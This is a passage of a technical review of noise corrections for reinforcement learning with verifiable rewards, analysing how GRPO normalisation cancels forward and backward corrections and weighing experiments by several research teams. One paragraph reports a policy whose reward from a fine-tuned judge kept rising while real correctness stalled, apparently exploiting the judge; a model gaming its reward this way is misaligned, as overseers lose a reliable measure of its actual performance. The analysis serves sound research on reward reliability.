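A rule-based checker always gives the same answer the same verdict, so its errors are not random in the way the model describes. The proofs still work if the wrongly rejected responses are otherwise typical of correct ones. If they share a format, an extra term remains:

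E[wg | c] = E[w | c] E[g | c] + Cov(w, g | c)

The covariance is the part of the update that comes from the checker treating equally correct responses differently. In the earlier two-format example, correct answers get an average weight of +0.08 in the low-risk format and −0.32 in the high-risk format, which a fifth of them use. The average contribution of a correct response is

0.8 × 0.08 × g(low) − 0.2 × 0.32 × g(high) = 0.064 × (g(low) − g(high))

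where g(low) and g(high) are the average gradients of correct responses in each format. The weights average to zero, but the update still moves probability from the high-risk format to the low-risk one.

Neither correction reduces this covariance term relative to the useful signal. The forward weight differs from the raw reward only by a constant, which leaves the covariance unchanged, and the backward correction multiplies the signal and the covariance by the same factor, 1/J. Cai and colleagues recommend checking whether superficial features predict the checker's verdicts. If so, they suggest improving the checker or modelling how its reliability varies between responses.

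Errors that depend on the problem can be worse. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object that the corrections assume independent errors, whereas wrong reference answers depend on the question and are hard to predict. Suppose the reference for one problem is wrong and 30% of the policy's wrong responses match it. The checker rejects every correct response to that problem, so ρ₁ is 1, ρ₀ is 0.3 and J is −0.3. The update then favors the wrong answer, even if J averaged over all problems is well above zero. Neither correction can reverse this if it uses the average rates. In Zhu and Kang's own test with wrong reference answers, the forward correction did about as well as plain GRPO.

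### Why GRPO's normalization cancels both corrections

The obvious way to apply either correction is to put the new values into GRPO in place of the rewards. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any change of the form u = ar + b with a positive a:

(u − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u) = a(r − mean of r) / (a × standard deviation of r)

Both corrections replace the reward r with ar + b. The backward correction has a = 1/J and b = −ρ₀/J, and the forward weight has a = 1 and b = ρ₁ − 1. Subtracting the mean reward removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a. A correction can therefore affect the normalized reward only through ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero.

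With ρ₀ = 0 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the backward correction changes the rewards in the earlier group of eight, which had two accepted responses, from 1 and 0 to 1.25 and 0. The group's mean reward is then 0.3125 and its standard deviation is 0.541, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction. Normalizing the forward weights gives the same two numbers.

Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by passing their coefficients directly to the part of GRPO that normally receives the advantages. For the forward correction, the default coefficient is w, with nothing subtracted. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group. They may also divide either coefficient by a scale, but the scale has to be fixed or change slowly, because dividing by the current group's standard deviation would bring the cancellation back.

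The table compares the resulting coefficients with GRPO's for ρ₀ = 0, ρ₁ = 0.2 and a scale of 1. Each cell gives the coefficient of an accepted response, then that of a rejected one.

| Accepted in a group of eight | GRPO | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | none / −0.80 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.07 / −0.36 | +0.20 / −0.80 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.36 / −1.07 | +0.20 / −0.80 |
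| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | +0.20 / none |

Subtracting the other responses' average removes ρ₀ from the numerator of the backward correction, so the two estimated rates affect the coefficients only through the common factor 1/J. If the software also divides by a running measure of the coefficients' spread, 1/J largely cancels too, because that measure contains the same factor.

El Mansouri and colleagues noticed the same cancellation. Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation, so the factor 1/J remains. For standard GRPO, they change the divisor to an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. They calculate this estimate from the variance of the corrected rewards, after subtracting the part that they expect the checker's errors to have added.

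This estimate is unreliable for small groups. In the example with two accepted responses, it makes every advantage about 14% larger than ordinary normalization would. With seven of eight accepted, the estimated variance is negative, because the formula implies that the checker rejected more correct responses than it actually did. The software then substitutes an arbitrary small positive number, which determines the size of the update.

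Their experiments also include a version of GRPO that corrects the rewards but keeps the ordinary divisor. By the algebra above, this should be the same method as uncorrected GRPO, but the two differed by up to 3.7 percentage points in final accuracy. This difference is more useful as a rough indication of how much two runs of the same method can differ, though El Mansouri and colleagues interpret it as evidence that both parts of their correction are necessary.

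### Subtracting a constant

Inserting the coefficients after normalization keeps the forward correction from canceling within each group, but the estimate still cancels on average. The forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant:

w = r − (1 − ρ₁)

With ρ₁ = 0.2, the software subtracts 0.8 from every reward. Since E[g] = 0, subtracting any constant b leaves the expected update unchanged:

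E[(r − b)g] = E[rg] − b E[g] = E[rg]

The forward correction therefore has the same expected update as the raw reward. This holds whether the estimated false-negative rate is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and it would hold if the estimate were replaced with a constant unrelated to the checker.

The raw reward already points in the right direction. Under the noise model,

E[rg] = E[(ρ₀ + Jc)g] = J E[cg]

This is the result proved for the forward correction. As long as J is positive and errors are independent of the response, false negatives make the expected update smaller without changing its direction.

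Cai and colleagues concede part of this in their appendices, where they note that the forward weight differs from the reward only by a constant. They add that subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, and that it has no expected effect on an update without clipping, but they argue that it still matters in real training. They do not conclude that the uncorrected update needs no change of direction. Their main text says that training on noisy rewards gives a biased gradient, but in their model the noise biases only the gradient's length.

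### What the estimate can still affect

The choice of constant can still matter in an actual run, which samples eight responses per problem and applies several other mechanisms to the update. The expected update is an average over unlimited samples and doesn't account for those mechanisms.

#### Variance

A constant can make individual updates more or less noisy. If the size of g is unrelated to the verdict, the noise depends on the mean square of the coefficient. With an acceptance rate a and a constant b, this is

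a(1 − a) + (a − b)²

The best constant to subtract from the reward is the acceptance rate, which GRPO approximates with the group's mean reward. The forward correction subtracts 1 − ρ₁, which equals the acceptance rate only for a policy that always answers correctly. When 25% of responses are accepted, the mean square of the resulting weights is 0.19 with the best constant, 0.25 with nothing subtracted, and 0.49 with the forward correction at ρ₁ = 0.2. The forward weights are noisier than raw rewards whenever the acceptance rate is below half of 1 − ρ₁.

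A more accurate estimate can therefore make training noisier. The earlier calculation from the appeal statistics gave an acceptance rate of about 7% and an estimated false-negative rate of about 0.78, which is probably far too high. With that estimate, the constant is 0.22 and the mean square is 0.09. If the true rate was 0.10, using it would have raised the constant to 0.90 and the mean square more than eightfold, to 0.75.

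Cai and colleagues prefer the forward correction partly because the backward correction divides by J, which can inflate its variance. But when the rates are fixed, dividing by J enlarges the useful signal and the noise by the same factor. The division does more harm when the estimated rates fluctuate, because the size of the update fluctuates with them.

#### Clipping and response length

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and clipping limits how far they can change the probability of each token. Once the probability of a token in a rejected response has fallen by a set fraction, further updates from that batch stop pushing it down. The constant then stops averaging out because it affects only some responses. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch because no probabilities have changed yet.

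Response length can matter from the first update. The objective that Cai and colleagues write down divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, L. With that division, subtracting b adds

−b E[g / L] = −b ∇E[1 / L]

to the expected update. This lowers the average of 1/L, which favors longer responses. GRPO has a similar effect because it subtracts the group's mean. At an acceptance rate of 25%, however, the forward correction's constant of 0.8 is about three times that mean, so its push toward longer responses is about three times as strong relative to the contrast between accepted and rejected responses. Longer reasoning might raise accuracy or run into the limit of 3,072 tokens, but neither result would show that the method had corrected the checker's errors.

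#### Step size and the KL penalty

An estimate of J is of little use for correcting the length of the expected update, because both teams use the AdamW optimizer. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so multiplying the whole objective by a constant hardly changes the steps.

If the objective includes a KL penalty, a factor that multiplies only the reward part changes the balance between the two. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training, and a coefficient β sets its strength. If false negatives shrink the reward part to 80% of its size, the penalty becomes 25% stronger relative to it. Lowering β by a fifth restores the balance without correcting individual rewards.

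Cai and colleagues use β = 0.001 and leave the KL penalty uncorrected. They suggest either dividing the forward weights by 1 − ρ₁, which restores the balance between the reward term and the KL penalty, or keeping the scale of the weights at 1 and tuning β or the learning rate. With a scale of 1, the estimated rate does not adjust this balance.

### Groups with no accepted response

The forward correction differs most from GRPO when the checker rejects every response in a group. GRPO then makes no update from the rewards, while the forward correction at ρ₁ = 0.2 gives each of the eight responses a weight of −0.8, which lowers their probabilities. When the checker accepts two of the eight, the weights add up to −4.4, so the forward correction lowers the probabilities of the sampled responses much more than it raises them.

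Such groups may have been very common in the reported training. If the policy had a 7% chance of acceptance on every problem, 56% of groups of eight would contain no accepted response. The share would be higher if some problems were harder than others. The 7% figure is uncertain, but at that rate GRPO would do nothing on more than half of the groups, and the forward correction would act on them.

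Lowering the probability of all eight responses carries some information. Because g averages to zero over all responses, the average gradient of a rejected response is −a/(1 − a) times that of an accepted one. At an acceptance rate of 5%, lowering a rejected response therefore produces an average update in the same direction as raising an accepted one with the same weight, but one nineteenth as large. The rest of the update is noise, which cancels over many groups but can move the policy considerably in a single update.

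Lowering the probability of sampled responses also raises the probability of responses that the policy did not sample. Xu, He and colleagues point out that rejected responses show what to avoid but not which responses should become more likely. They also cite research in which penalizing incorrect responses improved reasoning and kept the policy's answers varied. If the forward correction improves a model, the improvement might come entirely from this effect and not from the estimate of the checker's error rate.

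A run with a fixed constant would separate the two explanations. The software would use weights of +0.2 and −0.8 throughout training, without consulting a judge. If the resulting model were as good as one trained with continuous estimates, the estimates would not be responsible for the improvement. It would help to try several constants, including 0.5, because a constant that happened to match the true rate would not settle the question. Cai and colleagues varied the constant in their test with deliberately wrong rates, but only from 0.7 to 0.9 and with artificial noise.

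Both corrections also stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. This changes how much each problem counts, because GRPO's division gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. For a fair comparison, the uncorrected run should use raw rewards, subtract the average reward of the other responses and skip the division. With fixed rates and a KL coefficient adjusted for 1/J, this run would be almost identical to one with the backward correction.

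### What noise costs in theory

If the uncorrected update already points in the right direction, random errors can only do harm by making it smaller. Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about how much harm this does.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude that noise slows learning but does not change where it ends. They follow x, the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly. The average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In the simplest version of the model, x changes at the rate

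dx/dt = −η (J/σ) x²(1 − x)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is positive, x falls toward zero and the policy eventually answers correctly every time, provided that it could sometimes do so at the start. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, the policy ends up always wrong.

El Mansouri and colleagues derive the same slowdown. Relative to perfect rewards, checker errors multiply GRPO's expected update by J times the standard deviation of the true rewards, divided by that of the observed rewards. Without division by the standard deviation, the factor is just J, as Gupta and Joshi also note. For a checker that rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, the factors are:

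| Share of responses that are correct | Size of update with GRPO | Size of update without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With GRPO, false negatives weaken the update slightly on hard problems and much more on easy ones. When the policy gets nearly everything right, perfect rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the response to the few remaining mistakes. False negatives add variation to the observed rewards, which removes most of that amplification. This pattern describes large groups. In a group of eight, a false negative can still reject the only correct response that would have been accepted.

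The difference grows late in training. Rad and colleagues show that, without false negatives, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With any false negatives, it falls only in proportion to 1/t, so cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth takes about 100 times as many steps instead of 10. Their rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles training time is reasonable for the middle of training but greatly underestimates the time needed at the end.

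Rad and colleagues compared checkers with the same J of 0.3, and the one that made only false negatives produced a better policy than the one that made only false positives. They cite the late-training result in support, but that result predicts the opposite order, because false positives alone leave the faster 1/t² decline intact. Their formula for the start of training explains the finding better. The policy initially solved about 13% of the problems. At that accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, so the policy should learn about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives.

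False negatives also did little harm on their own in other experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising the false-negative rate from 5% to 50% barely changed the best reward when the false-positive rate was 5%, but clearly lowered it when the false-positive rate was 50%.

#### The effect of a KL penalty

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise does lead to a worse endpoint when training includes a KL penalty. In their model, the final success probability p on a problem satisfies

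log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + J / (βσ)

where p₀ is the reference model's success probability and σ is again the standard deviation of the observed rewards, here at the endpoint. Noise makes the last term smaller, so the policy ends closer to the reference model.

The papers are consistent. Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without a KL penalty, while El Mansouri and colleagues used one with β = 0.01. When Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty to their equation, they also find an endpoint that depends on J. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and training settles where that pull balances the push from the rewards. A smaller J weakens the push and so lowers the final accuracy. Without the penalty, nothing opposes the push, so training eventually reaches the same endpoint even if the push is weak.

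The worse endpoint matters only if the KL penalty is strong. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and the checker rejects 20% of correct responses. With β = 1, the formula gives a final success rate of 68% for perfect rewards and 56% for noisy ones. With β = 0.01, the last term is at least 160 even with the noise, so both final success rates are indistinguishable from 100%. The proof is correct, but at the KL coefficients either team used, the predicted loss in final accuracy is far too small to measure.

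Slower learning is therefore the more plausible effect of random false negatives in an actual run, which ends long before the policy reaches its theoretical endpoint. Rad and colleagues trained for only 1,410 steps and say they cannot determine the final accuracy from such runs. A lower score after a fixed number of steps is consistent with both theories. Both theories treat each problem separately and assume errors are independent of the response, so neither covers errors that the policy can learn to trigger or avoid.

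The same analysis suggests a control run for the correction that El Mansouri and colleagues use with Dr. GRPO. The correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which with AdamW is nearly the same as leaving the advantages unchanged and multiplying β by J. For ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, this means lowering β from 0.01 to 0.007. The match is not exact because the software also caps the gradient's size, and larger advantages reach that cap more often. If an uncorrected run with β = 0.007 did much worse than the corrected run, the KL balance could not explain the correction's benefit, and the next things to check would be the gradient cap and random variation between runs.

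## What training experiments show

Cai and colleagues report that appeals with forward correction beat ordinary rule-based rewards on all four models they trained, although in theory an estimated false-negative rate can improve training only slightly. Other teams got gains from a judge without any correction, and one found that forward correction has no effect when the reference answers are wrong.

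### The main comparison

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one pass each through DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Their main measure is pass@1, the share of attempts that are correct, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

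The first version of the paper covered three of the models. Its averages over the six benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based reward | Judge as the only reward | Appeals that overturn rewards | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.7 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 40.1 | 42.5 |
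| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The current version adds the Llama model and uses five random seeds. Appeals with forward correction now beat the rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points, so the DeepSeek model's gain is smaller than the 2.8 points in the table. The smallest model's averages for rules, appeals and forward correction have not changed. Appeals that only overturn rewards still do worse than the rule-based checker alone on three of the four models.

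For the smallest model, more than four fifths of the gain from the forward correction came from AIME 2024, where it added 5.3 points, and AIME 2025, where it added 5.1. Each of these benchmarks has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as the 500 problems of MATH500, where the corrected model did slightly worse than the one trained on rules. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is more convincing, although its average gain is no larger, because it improved by between 1.1 and 2.9 points on every benchmark.

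The choice of random seeds probably doesn't explain the gain. The current version gives the smallest model's scores as 33.7 ± 0.8 and 31.6 ± 0.4. If the ± values are standard deviations over five seeds, the difference is about five standard errors. But every run is scored on the same 60 AIME problems, so repeating the runs doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to other problems.

#### Eight attempts instead of one

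Pass@8 counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. The current version reports it for all four models:

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based reward | Judge as the only reward | Appeals that overturn rewards | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.7 | 42.6 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 |
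| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.2 | 27.7 | 16.4 | 23.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.3 | 53.3 | 44.6 | 52.0 | 54.6 |

Here the forward correction beat the rule-based reward on two models and fell slightly short on the other two. If the correction worked mainly by keeping the policy's answers varied, pass@8 should have gained at least as much as pass@1, but that happened only with the DeepSeek model. Training the Llama model on the judge's verdicts alone left it almost seven points below where it started.

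Some of the pass@8 scores look odd. With rule-based rewards, the smallest model solved 69.4% of MATH500 problems in one attempt and 69.6% in eight, while eight attempts raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.0% to 34.3%. For extra attempts to help so little on MATH500, the model would have to solve nearly every problem either always or never. It seems more likely that the team ran the two evaluations differently, so small differences in pass@8 deserve little weight.

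None of these runs used perfectly graded rewards, so the comparison cannot show how much the checker's errors hurt performance, or what share of that loss the correction recovered.

### Errors added on purpose

In a second set of runs, Cai and colleagues knew the true error rates because they added random errors to the rewards themselves, accepting 10% of wrong responses and rejecting 20% of correct ones. The noise-free runs probably treated the rule-based checker's verdicts as the truth, because the pass@8 scores labeled "Oracle" in the paper's first version appear under rule-based rewards in the current version.

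Uncorrected training suffered badly from the added errors. Both corrections recovered most of the loss, and the forward correction did as well as the backward correction or slightly better. The team also tested the Llama model on general knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 28.4 |
| No added errors | 61.1 | 73.9 | 55.9 | 29.1 |
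| Added errors, no correction | 50.0 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 19.4 |
| Added errors, backward correction | 60.8 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| Added errors, forward correction | 61.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 29.2 |

The uncorrected model loses far more accuracy than the theory predicts. With these error rates J is 0.7, so the expected update should keep its direction but shrink somewhat. That would slow learning, but it would not lower the score on GPQA, a science test, by 30 points. GPQA offers four options per question, so 19.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a readable answer.

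Some of the corrections' benefit may come from no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. Dropping that step requires no estimate of the error rates. In a group of eight wrong responses, the added errors have a 57% chance of causing the checker to accept at least one. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.43 under the backward correction and +0.20 under the forward correction.

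#### Deliberately wrong rates

Cai and colleagues also tested both corrections with the wrong rates, using the smallest model and the same added errors. They varied the assumed false-negative rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and, for the backward correction, the assumed false-positive rate from 0 to 0.2. The backward correction did well when the assumed rates were too low and got worse as they rose above the true ones, while the forward correction's results hardly changed.

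The team presents this as robustness, which would mean that practitioners need only a rough estimate. But results would also stay flat if the estimate had no useful effect. If a rate of 0.1 works as well as 0.2 when the true rate is 0.2, tracking the rate at every update brings little benefit, at least within that range. The test does not cover errors as large as those a weak judge can cause. In the worked example with a weak policy, using the judge without correction gave an estimate of 0.43 when the true rate was 0.10.

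#### Errors that depend on format

The largest reported benefit of correction is with the simulated checker that rejects 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones. The average score was 17.6 without correction and 31.9 with it. Gupta and Joshi quote 20.4 and 31.2, presumably from an earlier version.

This result is hard to explain. A single-rate correction leaves the same gap of 0.40 between the average weights of the two formats, so it cannot have removed the penalty for writing in the high-risk format. The uncorrected score is also surprisingly low. It is below the untrained averages of all three models in the first table, and the Llama model is too weak to have produced the corrected score, so the uncorrected run seems to have made its model worse. When Egashira and colleagues had an otherwise exact checker reject correct answers in one common format, their models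 lost only about half a point, so something other than the format penalty probably went wrong in the uncorrected run but not in the corrected one.

#### A stronger checker

On the smallest model, Cai and colleagues compared replacing a poor checker with keeping it and correcting for its errors. One run used Math-Verify as its checker. The other kept the simpler checker, sent appeals to Math-Verify instead of a language model, and applied the forward correction. The run with Math-Verify as its checker averaged 30.7 on pass@1 and 35.2 on pass@8, while the corrected run averaged 33.5 and 39.9.

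The result suggests that the benefit does not depend on using a language model as the judge. It is weaker evidence that the correction improves training with a good checker, because the corrected run got its reward mainly from the simpler checker. The paper also mentions fixed artificial error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in this experiment. If the team added those errors to the rewards, the 30.7 is not Math-Verify's result in normal use.

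The corrected model scored 72.0 on MATH500 and 14.2 on AIME 2024, compared with 68.6 and 20.3 in the main experiment. The two averages are almost the same, but evidently the benchmarks that improve vary a great deal between setups.

### TinyV's gains from overturning rewards

Xu and colleagues found that overturning rewards helps. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems for 12 passes, with and without TinyV reviewing every boxed answer that Prime Verifier rejected. These are the final scores in percent:

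| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
| MATH500 | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
| AMC 2023 and 2024 | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math. Xu and colleagues built that benchmark from about 250 problems whose answers are hard for rules to check, and they graded it with language models. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 1.6-point gain comes mostly from AMC, where the scores imply four more solved problems out of 83.

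TinyV's advantage is therefore clearest, as expected, on answers in forms that rule-based checkers cannot parse. A policy trained with rules alone gets little reward for learning to solve such problems. On ordinary benchmarks, the choice of training problems mattered about as much as the choice of checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.9 on the three ordinary benchmarks both when trained on DeepScaleR with rules alone and when trained on the harder-to-check problems with TinyV.

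### Why the two teams disagree

Both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with appeals that overturn rewards. The model's average score rose by 2.8 points in Xu and colleagues' runs but fell by 1.8 in the first version of Cai and colleagues' paper. The policy model cannot explain these opposite results because both teams used the same one, but several other differences between the experiments might.

Cai and colleagues used no benchmark like HardVerify-Math. Excluding that benchmark, the contrast is between a gain of 1.6 points and a loss of 1.8. Their evaluation prompt asks for a boxed answer so that it can be read by a rule-based checker, which gives no credit for correct answers it cannot parse. This could hide a benefit of overturning, but it does not easily explain a loss.

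Xu and colleagues chose problems on which Prime Verifier had already rejected correct answers, so there were many wrong rejections to fix. Cai and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, which Xu and colleagues describe as having answers that are easy to verify. Suppose TinyV overturns 85% of wrong rejections and 15% of correct ones. If 38.5% of rejections are wrong, as in Xu and colleagues' audit, 78% of its overturns are correct. If only 5% are wrong, 23% are correct. The same judge would then mostly fix reward errors in one run but mostly add them in the other.

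**The share of rejections appealed.** Xu and colleagues appealed every rejection with a boxed answer, while Cai and colleagues appealed a random tenth. Appealing only a sample reduces repairs and mistakes in the same proportion, so it shrinks the effect without turning a gain into a loss. However, it can also give identical answers different rewards, which might itself do some harm.

Xu and colleagues trained their judge, TinyV, on Prime Verifier's rejections and gave it the reference answer. Cai and colleagues used another checker and may not have given their judge the reference answer. In their MATH500 counts, 168 wrong responses were accepted, which suggests that the judge made many more mistakes than its designers intended.

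Easy-to-check problems combined with a lenient judge seem the most likely explanation. In the smallest model's run, only about 1.9% of all responses had their rewards overturned, but even that share could affect training. If the overturns were spread evenly, about one in seven groups of eight responses would contain one, and where the checker had accepted nothing else in the group, that response would receive the full +2.65 advantage.

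The corrected run counts against this explanation, because it had a larger share of overturned responses, 2.6%, and the best score. If those overturns changed rewards, as one of the paper's appendices states, they cannot have done much damage unless the forward correction made up for it. The correction's weight of +0.20 for an accepted response would limit the effect of each mistake.

Neither team tried overturning the checker's rejections on the other team's problems. Running TinyV on every DeepScaleR rejection, with the reference answer in its prompt, would separate the effect of the problems from the effect of the judge.

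### Other tests of a second opinion

Huang and colleagues also had a language model review everything the rules rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.3 points over rules alone. This gain is close to what Xu and colleagues found and supports the view that overturning rejections can help when there are enough false negatives to recover.

In the same study, the training reward from a fine-tuned judge that generates text kept rising but stopped reflecting real correctness at around step 450. TinyV is also a fine-tuned judge, and its runs may have been too short to reveal a similar failure, since twelve passes through 5,000 problems in batches of 128 come to about 470 updates. However, the setups differ, and TinyV's short input gives a policy less to exploit.

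In these experiments, making a verifier more accurate helped much more when the verifier was poor than when it was already reliable. The more accurate xVerify brought a gain of only 0.8 points over Math-Verify. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

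### Gains with rates measured before training

El Mansouri and colleagues measured both error rates on a fifth of the problems and then kept them fixed. A reward model, not a rule-based checker, supplied the rewards. They report these accuracies in percent:

| Policy and algorithm | Task | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.61 | 74.88 | 2.27 |
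| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.90 | 73.20 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 63.98 | 68.50 | 4.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.52 | 59.21 | 6.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47 | 79.12 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 75.18 | 2.81 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | APPS (code) | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.01 | 10.50 | 1.49 |
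| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | APPS (code) | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.55 | 8.68 | 0.13 |

All eight gains are positive, which would be unlikely if the correction had no effect. Their size is less certain, because two methods that should be equivalent differed by up to 3.7 points in the same experiments, and only two of the eight gains are larger than that. Gupta and Joshi list the study among those that used a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. They also point out that the models were trained without clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score under added noise by about 6 points, nearly as much as the largest gain in the table.

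The runs with artificial errors are another reason for caution. With error rates of 5% and 15%, Llama-3.2-1B scored 60.11% without correction and 70.55% with it. Without any errors, it scored only 65.69%. The correction makes the expected update equal to the noise-free one, so it should not beat noise-free training by almost 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Chance differences between runs are a simpler explanation, especially since Llama-3.2-3B scored higher with heavy uncorrected noise (52.56%) than with light noise (51.01%).

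Because the rates stayed fixed, these experiments provide no evidence for measuring them continuously. Their gains in mathematics, 2.3 to 6.7 points, are mostly larger than the 1.4 to 2.4 points that Cai and colleagues report, but the models, tasks and sources of reward differ too much for a direct comparison.

### When the reference answers are wrong

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on errors that come from the data. They took answers to DeepScaleR problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given and that had been marked wrong, and used them as the reference answers. This imitates a team that has a model write its answer key. An earlier study had treated every answer in the set as wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% were correct or unusable. Removing these left 12,769 problems.

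They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half of the reference answers wrong. Plain GRPO and five modified algorithms, including the forward correction, all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. None of the five beat plain GRPO on the noisy data by more than 2 points on every benchmark. The forward correction used the true error rates, so a better estimate of them could not have improved its results.

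Such errors are especially harmful because the policy already tends to make them. When all the references were wrong, the average training reward was 149% higher than with clean data, because the model matched its own typical mistakes more easily than it solved the problems. Correcting for an average error rate cannot fix this, as in the earlier example of a wrong reference.

Zhu and Kang found the same with real dataset errors. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. When the forward correction was used with the original examples, the models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples. On GPT-OSS-120B, the forward correction did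 significantly worse than plain GRPO.

This limits what appeals can achieve, because a judge that relies on the same wrong reference will uphold the rejection. It does not refute the correction for its intended case, a checker that fails to parse correct answers. Zhu and Kang also regard checker errors as engineering problems that teams can often fix, and wrong labels as the more persistent problem. That is a reason for a team with a limited budget to spend it on the reference answers first.

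### How far the results carry

Most of the evidence for the corrections comes from small Qwen models. Cai and colleagues trained models with at most 7 billion parameters, and El Mansouri and colleagues trained models with at most 4 billion. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 use a Qwen model. The survey covers work up to September 2026 and describes only one independent test of the forward correction, by Zhu and Kang.

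Some Qwen models may have seen the test questions, which makes their results less reliable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A two-point gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method supplies better information. AIME 2025 is a better test because the gains from random rewards largely vanished there. On that benchmark, the forward correction added 5.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but only 1.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The Llama model is also a useful check, and its pass@1 rose by at least 1.4 points while its pass@8 fell by 0.9.

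Two measurements would be more informative about the online estimate than another benchmark. Cai and colleagues do not compare the estimated false-negative rate with one based on human labels, so its accuracy in the runs that produced the gains is unknown. They also do not report a run on real checker errors that replaces the estimate with a fixed constant. In their runs with added errors, the forward correction used fixed rates and worked well even when those rates were wrong. Testing a fixed constant on real errors would take less compute than the online estimate because it needs no judge.
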